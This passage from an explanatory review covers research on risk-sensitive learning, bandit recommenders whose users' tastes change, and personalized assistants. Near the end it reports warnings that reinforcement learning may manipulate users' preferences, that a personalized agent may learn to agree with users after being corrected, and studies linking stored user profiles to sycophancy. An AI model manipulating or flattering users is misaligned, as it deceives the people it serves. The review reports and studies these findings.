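2√(ln(4N)/2n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

For five models and 50,000 cases, this comes to 1.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. A version for infinite sets of models replaces N with the number of orders in which the models can rank the cases by loss.

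To carry this guarantee over to a risk functional ρ, they require a Hölder condition:

|ρ(F) − ρ(G)| ≤ L × d(F, G)ᵖ

F and G are two distributions, d is a distance between them, and L and p are positive constants. The condition ensures that similar distributions have similar risks. In the simplest case, p is 1 and d is the largest vertical gap between the curves, so an error of ε in the curve causes an error of at most Lε in the risk. The developer can therefore use a single estimate of the curve to evaluate any number of such functionals.

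The guarantee is much looser for some functionals than for others. If losses lie between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the mean but 20 for the CVaR of the worst 5%. An error of 1.6 points in the curve could then shift the CVaR by about 0.33, a third of the scale. Quantiles such as the median fail the condition, because a tiny change in the curve can move a quantile a long way when few losses lie near it.

For training, Liu and colleagues use distortion risks, a large family that includes the mean, CVaR and human risk. After sorting n losses from smallest to largest, they give the i-th loss the weight

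g(1 − (i − 1)/n) − g(1 − i/n)

where g is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If g(x) = x, every loss gets the same weight. For the CVaR of the worst fifth of ten cases, the two largest losses get a weight of one half each and the others get zero. Each training step computes and sorts the losses, multiplies each case's gradient by its weight, and moves the model's parameters accordingly. A little random noise keeps the parameters away from points where the risk has no gradient.

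The 2019 paper used a similar procedure without proving that it converges. The new paper proves that the gradients shrink towards zero on average, so training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though a better solution may exist. The procedure has to sort the whole dataset at every step, and the paper leaves a version for small batches to future work.

In one experiment, the paper compared five ready-made image classifiers that are all about 69% to 70% accurate on ImageNet. Three of them show how much the choice of risk functional can matter:

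| Measure (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.247 | 1.283 | 1.829 |
| Mean plus half the variance | 5.353 | 4.376 | 14.416 |
| Human risk, a = 0.3, b = 0.4 | 1.382 | 1.336 | 2.214 |
| Human risk, a = 0.2, b = 0.8 | 1.225 | 1.239 | 1.845 |

ResNet-18 is best by mean loss and under mild weighting of the extremes, while GoogLeNet is best under stronger weighting. The guarantee for risks assumes that losses have an upper limit. The loss in this experiment has no such limit, so the guarantee covers the curves but not strictly the figures in the table.

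The paper also describes networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset to minimize four different risks. Each objective generally fell during training and on test data, but training on the mean did not necessarily reduce the CVaR of the worst 5%. In a smaller experiment, a classifier trained on that CVaR avoided large losses by giving nearly every case a probability of about 50%, which made its predictions almost useless.

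### Judging a policy from old records

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, had already applied the same idea to decisions. For example, a hospital may want to know how a new treatment policy would perform when it only has records from the old one. The method weights each record by how many times as often the new policy would have made the same choice. If the old policy gave a drug to 10% of similar patients and the new one would give it to 50%, each record of a patient who got the drug counts five times. The reweighted records are used to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, which is then used to estimate the mean, variance, CVaR and other risks.

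Because large weights make the estimate noisy, the paper adds a version that starts from a model of the outcomes and uses the records to correct it. On one dataset this version needed about a tenth as much data for the same accuracy, but on another it did worse with small samples because the outcome model was poor. Both tests used classification data converted into decision problems. Liu's *Publications* page lists an extension to sequences of decisions, where multiplying the weights across steps can make them extremely large or close to zero.

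### Should a system copy people's attitude to risk?

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, overweighting rare events is a mistake. People may dread a large loss however strongly they like, but they should multiply that dread by the loss's true probability. A system that inflates the probability will sacrifice too much to avoid rare harms and, as model D shows, to pursue rare successes.

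People may have a good reason to distort probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) belongs to a line of research that traces the distortion to how the mind combines noisy impressions of probability with prior expectations. A person with only a vague sense of the odds might be right to adjust them. A developer who has measured losses on 50,000 cases knows the odds much better and so has less reason to adjust them, except in the far tails, where data are scarce.

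*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) takes the opposite approach and corrects for the distortion by applying the inverse of the weighting function to a model's probabilities before showing them to people. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, people treat a 4% chance roughly as they should treat a 10% chance, so the system would report a true 10% as about 4%. This might lead to better decisions, but it requires deliberately showing people a false probability.

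In a paper on Liu's *Publications* page, she and Edward Kennedy also propose choosing medical treatments by the median outcome among similar patients, so that extreme outcomes in a small fraction of them cannot dominate the decision.

People also differ in how they weigh risk. In the 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a and b depend on the user, but they use the same values for everyone, based on a median person. Liu later criticized RLHF for pooling people in much the same way. The 2022 framework lets decision-makers compare models under their own attitude to risk, but it does not learn that attitude from their choices.

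In the fairness experiments, it is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Model B serves an identifiable tenth of people badly, so it does not offer each person a gamble. The other 90% might accept a risk that falls on someone else. The choice then depends on how much inequality is acceptable, which studies of how people bet with their own money can't settle. CVaR seems easier to defend here because it explicitly gives priority to those who do worst.

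### Prospect theory in language-model training

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) brought prospect theory to language models with *KTO*, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from comparisons between answers. KTO scores each answer against a reference point, and the benefit of further improvement levels off. It leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model could give. Liu's 2019 paper, by contrast, used probability weighting and set aside the part of the theory that KTO keeps.

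KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. These results are weak evidence that imitating human attitudes helps, because people feel losses more strongly than gains, while KTO generally worked best when good answers counted at least as much as bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from money. They also warn that KTO by default resolves disagreements in favour of the majority, the problem that led Liu to personalization.

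Sijia Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored probability weighting in *Humanline*. Their method limits how far the probability of each word or word piece can move from its probability in a reference copy of the model, and frequently updates that copy. They prove that a similar limit in common training methods, which developers introduced for stability, is a special case of sampling answers according to probabilities as people distort them. Training on fresh answers otherwise gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed set, but with these changes the fixed set worked as well. Most of the gain came from updating the reference copy, so the result is weak evidence that human probability weighting helps. *Humanline* assumes that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of money, and raises the question of whether the strength of the distortion should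 be personalized.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) is closer to Liu's mathematical work. It uses human ratings of the harmfulness of answers to keep a chosen distortion risk below a set level. The guarantee holds for finite samples, and the model doesn't need retraining.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, a robotics study by Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), aims to learn each person's attitude to risk. If someone rejects a fast route because of a small chance of collision, an ordinary reward model may assign little value to speed. The study instead jointly estimates what the person values and how they weight probabilities. In simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians, this led to better choices when the simulated users distorted probabilities, but worse ones when they did not. The method has not yet been tried with real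 people. Neither this study nor *KTO* nor *Humanline* cites Liu's work on risk.

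## What if people's preferences change, or the system changes them?

P-RLHF stops updating a user's embedding when training ends, so it treats that person's tastes as fixed from then on. Liu's research on recommender systems, most of which predates her work on language models, does not make this assumption. It covers how a system should act when tastes change, and what to do when the system itself is changing them.

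Theorists often describe a recommender as a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. At each step the system picks one of several options, or "arms", such as a genre of music, and observes a reward, such as a rating. It must balance trying arms it has rarely picked against returning to the one that has done best so far. Its regret is how much less reward it collects than it would have by always picking the best arm. Good algorithms keep regret after T steps to roughly √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee assumes that an arm's rewards always follow the same distribution, which is false if, for example, people enjoy a song less after hearing it many times in a row.

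### Tastes that wear out and recover

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let each arm's reward fall with exposure and recover with rest. An arm has a satiation level s, which stays at zero until the system first picks it and then follows

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + noise

rewardₜ = b − λsₜ

Here u is 1 if the system picked the arm at that step and 0 otherwise. The base reward b is how much the user likes the arm when satiation is zero. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ is how strongly satiation reduces the user's enjoyment.

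Suppose b = 10, λ = 2 and γ = 0.5, with no noise. The first pull earns 10. Satiation then rises to 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so the second pull earns 9. After that pull, satiation rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, so the third earns 8.5. A fourth pull in a row would earn 8.25. If the system instead rests the arm for one round after the third pull, satiation falls to 0.4375 and the next pull earns 9.125.

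The simplest strategy, called greedy, is to always pick the arm with the highest reward at the moment. Liu and colleagues prove that this is optimal when all arms have the same b, γ and λ and there is no noise. Any two pulls of the same arm, d steps apart, reduce the total reward by λγᵈ, so a good schedule keeps repeats far apart. The greedy strategy does this by cycling through the arms in a fixed order.

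When arms differ, the greedy strategy can earn less than another schedule. Take three rounds and two arms, A with a base reward of 10 and B with 10.75, where λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The greedy strategy plays B twice, for 10.75 and 10.25, and then earns 10 from either arm, for a total of 31. Playing B, A, B earns 10.75 + 10 + 10.5 = 31.25, because B's reward partly recovers while the user has A. Finding the best schedule takes a long time when there are many rounds, so Liu and colleagues plan only w rounds at a time. In a simulation with 30 rounds, planning all of them at once took 27 minutes, while planning up to 15 at a time took under two seconds and earned nearly as much.

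A real system would also have to learn b, γ and λ. The paper's algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, first plays each arm many times in a row. The first reward reveals b. If xⱼ is the drop from that first reward at the j-th pull, then

xⱼ₊₁ = γxⱼ + λγ + noise

which is a straight line. In the example above the drops are 0, 1 and 1.5, which give a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1, so γ is 0.5 and λ is 1/0.5 = 2. With noisy data, the algorithm fits the line by least squares. It then plans w steps at a time as if its estimates were exact.

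For K arms, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than K^(1/2) T^(2/3) log T. Regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than with fixed tastes. However, the benchmark is lenient. It is the best schedule for each block of w steps, given the satiation the algorithm has already caused, so the algorithm isn't penalized in later blocks for satiating the user in earlier ones. The exploration stage is also tiring for the user, because it plays each arm many times in a row (about 20 times with 1,000 steps and five arms). Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated users, who couldn't stop using the system.

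*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which Liu co-wrote, models users who may leave for good when they don't click on a recommendation. Users also belong to hidden types, so each click is a clue to their tastes. In one example, 40% of users click on economics articles half the time and on sports articles 40% of the time. The other 60% click on economics 28% of the time and on sports 39%. Everyone leaves at the first article they don't click. The best policy recommends sports for seven rounds and then switches to economics, because users who are still there are slightly more likely than at the start to be of the first type. A system that always recommends sports loses only about 0.00001 clicks per user by comparison, but its total loss, or regret, grows in proportion to the number of users. For two types and two categories,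 the paper's learning algorithm keeps regret to roughly the square root of that number.

### Do real tastes move within half an hour?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested the assumption that tastes are fixed by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to read comics and rate each one from 1 to 9. Of the 360 people who finished the study, 316 passed checks that they had paid attention. The test of fixed tastes uses 78 of them, who were randomly assigned to read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, in one of two orders. One group of 40 rotated through the series, while the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If tastes were fixed, each series should have scored about the same in both groups.

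To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled participants between the groups 10,000 times and compared the real gap with the shuffled ones. Rotation raised the average rating by 0.57 points for a liberal political series, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for a family series. After correction for multiple tests, these three gaps were significant at the 10% level, while those for the office and gag series were not. At the more usual 5% level, the gap for the family series would not be significant either. Liu and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fixed, even over half an hour.

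The evidence is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The confidence intervals treat one person's ten ratings of a series as independent, even though some people rate everything higher than others do. The p-values are about as small as those intervals imply, but shuffling whole participants should have produced larger ones. People's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so two groups of this size would typically differ by 0.23 points by chance over all 50 comics, and by more over a single series. The gap for the liberal series is still suggestive by that standard, but the gap for the family series is not.

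The pattern was clearer when the researchers separated daily comics readers from everyone else. The 45 lighter readers gave higher ratings under rotation in every series, by 0.94 points on average, about three times the difference chance would typically produce. The 33 daily readers gave higher ratings when each series came in one block, by 0.59 points on average. Rebounding bandits cannot explain the daily readers' ratings, because repetition never increases enjoyment in that model. Pooling all 78 people hid these opposite reactions, the same problem Liu later found in RLHF. The researchers made this split only to explore their main result, so it needs to be tested again. They also acknowledge that few people read 50 comics in one sitting, and that boredom with the task may have affected the ratings.

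The participants outside this test either chose their own genres or followed a bandit algorithm. Of those who chose for themselves, 81% said the comics had captured their preferences well, the highest share of any group. Two of the algorithms, however, received higher total ratings. Liu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that ratings don't measure everything people value.

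### Modelling influence in both directions

Satiation wears off, but a recommender may also change its users in lasting ways, and those users then give it different data to learn from. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, a position paper by Liu and three co-authors, call for researchers to write down both halves of this loop in a formal interaction model. Each user has an internal state x, such as a set of tastes, and two equations:

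xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

The input u is what the AI system shows the user, y is what the system can observe, such as a click, and w covers outside influences. The function f describes how the user changes, and g describes how the user behaves. The AI system has a similar pair of equations, with users' behaviour as its input. The definition requires the system's output to affect the user's state. Rebounding bandits meet this requirement, with satiation as the state, but a recommender that only improves its estimate of a fixed taste does not.

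In the paper's example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the latest video. Watch time is quality times attention span. If quality stays at q, attention settles at 2q and watch time at 2q². Doubling the quality therefore doubles watch time at first but eventually quadruples it, so a short trial would underestimate the benefit.

Dean and colleagues propose four uses for such models and suggest which features matter most for each:

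| Use | Example | What the model needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Specify an interaction | Simulating the long-run fairness of bank loans | Enough detail to say exactly how users react |
| Monitor it | Measuring, in a Kenyan field experiment, what it costs people to game a decision rule | Quantities that researchers can measure |
| Anticipate its effects | Working out whether a scoring rule encourages real improvement or gaming | Simplicity |
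| Control its effects | Ranking posts on Twitter by their value to users instead of by engagement | Measurable goals, simplicity and tolerance of errors in the model |

A designer must also choose a type of model, such as a game for competing creators or a dynamical system for drifting tastes. Dean and colleagues reviewed recommender research and found that researchers mostly use models to anticipate or control effects, and rarely to specify interactions for realistic simulators or to monitor real interactions. Researchers also tend to model viewers and creators separately, although polarization and addiction probably depend on both.

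### Can anyone measure a taste that the system helped to form?

Monitoring may be scarce partly because it is difficult. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that some models are unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of observable data can determine their parameters. Suppose a recommender shows someone mostly political videos for a month, and that person clicks on more and more of them. The clicks alone can't show whether the videos created an interest in politics or the recommender discovered one that was already there.

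Randomly varying what people see, as the comics study did, can separate them. But each participant went through only one sequence, so the study can estimate the average effect for a group but not what a particular person would have liked after a different sequence. Explore-Estimate-Plan avoids the problem by assuming that b never changes and that the first pull reveals it. Real users arrive with years of exposure, and if a system changed b, they would have no stable baseline to return to.

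Even if a system could measure preferences perfectly, it would still be unclear whether it should serve people's earlier tastes or their current ones. A system that maximizes ratings can succeed by making its users easier to please, and Dean and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may manipulate preferences without anyone intending it. A formal interaction model could reveal such a shift, but not every shift is harmful, since someone who came to love jazz through recommendations would probably not want their old taste back.

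An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how a system responds to people instead of measuring what they want. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which Liu co-wrote, defines two such measures. Reachability is the highest probability of being recommended a particular item that a user could achieve by changing their own ratings over k rounds. Instability is the largest change in a user's recommendations that someone else could cause by changing their own ratings.

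Both measures can apply to a person's past or future behavior. Suppose someone sees only cat videos. If they would have seen more variety had they rated some of those videos badly, the narrow feed reflects their choices. If they now turn to dog videos and the feed still shows only cats, they lack control over it.

Sharma and colleagues tested the measures on a million film ratings. Giving people five rounds of changes instead of one made films easier to reach, but also let others interfere more easily. A simpler recommender based on matrix factorization, which represents each user and film as an array of numbers, had higher reachability but lower stability than a recurrent neural network. The paper contradicts itself on whether making recommendations more random increases or reduces reachability. An auditor can estimate both measures by querying the system, without seeing its internals.

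High reachability doesn't guarantee practical control, because it is calculated as if the user knows exactly which ratings to give. It also doesn't measure whether the system has changed what the user wants, so a user with high reachability may be able to leave the cat videos but no longer want to.

### When is a platform responsible for what people see?

In *When Curation Becomes Creation*, Liu, Hadfield-Menell and Lipton (2021) discuss responsibility for these effects. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for most content that their users provide. It distinguishes services that carry information from people who create it. Liu and colleagues argue that this distinction no longer fits social media, because platforms hold an enormous stock of short posts, containing almost any claim or opinion, which their algorithms can assemble into almost any picture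 of events.

Liu and colleagues compare this with other ways of assembling material. A website that links to whole articles resembles a DJ who chooses songs. A blogger who combines words and quotations from elsewhere is plainly an author. Someone who builds a story from single sentences taken out of context falls between the two, but closer to the blogger. Twitter's trending topics page did much the same with tweets. They conclude that platforms' growing influence must at some point bring greater responsibilities.

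Liu and colleagues show that curation can be a creative act, but they decline to say how much curation should make a platform liable. They discuss a proposed bill under which any service that used an algorithm to rank or recommend information would have counted as a creator. That seems too broad, since it would treat a simple ranking much like a story built from fragments. They also predicted that platforms would summarize and paraphrase posts. By their reasoning, an assistant that writes its own answers is much closer to creating content than to curating it.

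### Assistants that keep learning

Liu's HUMAIN Lab describes its long-term goal as a "caring and capable personal AI assistant" and gives Baymax, the robot nurse from a Disney film, as an example. The assistant should keep learning for as long as someone uses it, and track that person's goals, preferences and changing circumstances while respecting their privacy.

Researchers at Meta and Princeton have built part of such a system, without Liu's involvement. Their paper, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent that keeps a written memory for each user. The agent asks before acting if the memory doesn't settle what the user wants, and revises the memory if the user corrects it afterwards. The questions help with a new user, but they can't reveal an outdated memory, because the agent doesn't ask when its memory already gives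 an answer. Liang and colleagues prove that, without corrections, errors after a change in preferences can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If one correction is enough to update the memory, the agent makes at most about one such error per change.

They tested this with simulated users who had unusual tastes, and then changed those tastes partway through:

| Agent | Household tasks, before change | Household tasks, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
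|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The figures are the share of new tasks the agent got right after it had a chance to learn the relevant tastes. On household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after tastes changed than one with no memory. Most of the benefit comes from corrections. Once the agent has had time to learn, questions add at most a few percentage points.

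The experimenters imposed every change of taste, so the agent could not influence its users. The simulation is therefore not what Dean and colleagues call a formal interaction model. An agent that follows every change will also follow the ones it caused. If a user corrects it for disagreeing, it may store a note to agree next time.

Recent studies suggest that knowing about a user can make today's assistants more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more undue agreement in models with alignment training, though not in Llama 4 Scout, which may have built poor profiles. Information about the user also did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared nine models with and without personalization. When personalized,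 seven used significantly more emotionally validating language in moral disputes, and six did so when giving personal advice. Yet in the advice setting, personalization made the models less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, so an assistant can become warmer without agreeing more.

Researchers have begun to separate these effects more precisely. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant with memory accepts a user's false facts, confirms memories it doesn't hold or endorses exaggerated value claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares a model's answers when it receives no profile, the user's own profile or a very different person's profile. If the other person's profile increased agreement as much as the user's own, knowledge of the user could not be the cause.

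All four studies examine what assistants write, which is easier to measure than its effect on readers. Researchers could test whether a personalized assistant changes its users' views by randomly assigning people to a personalized or an ordinary assistant and comparing their views before and after months of use.
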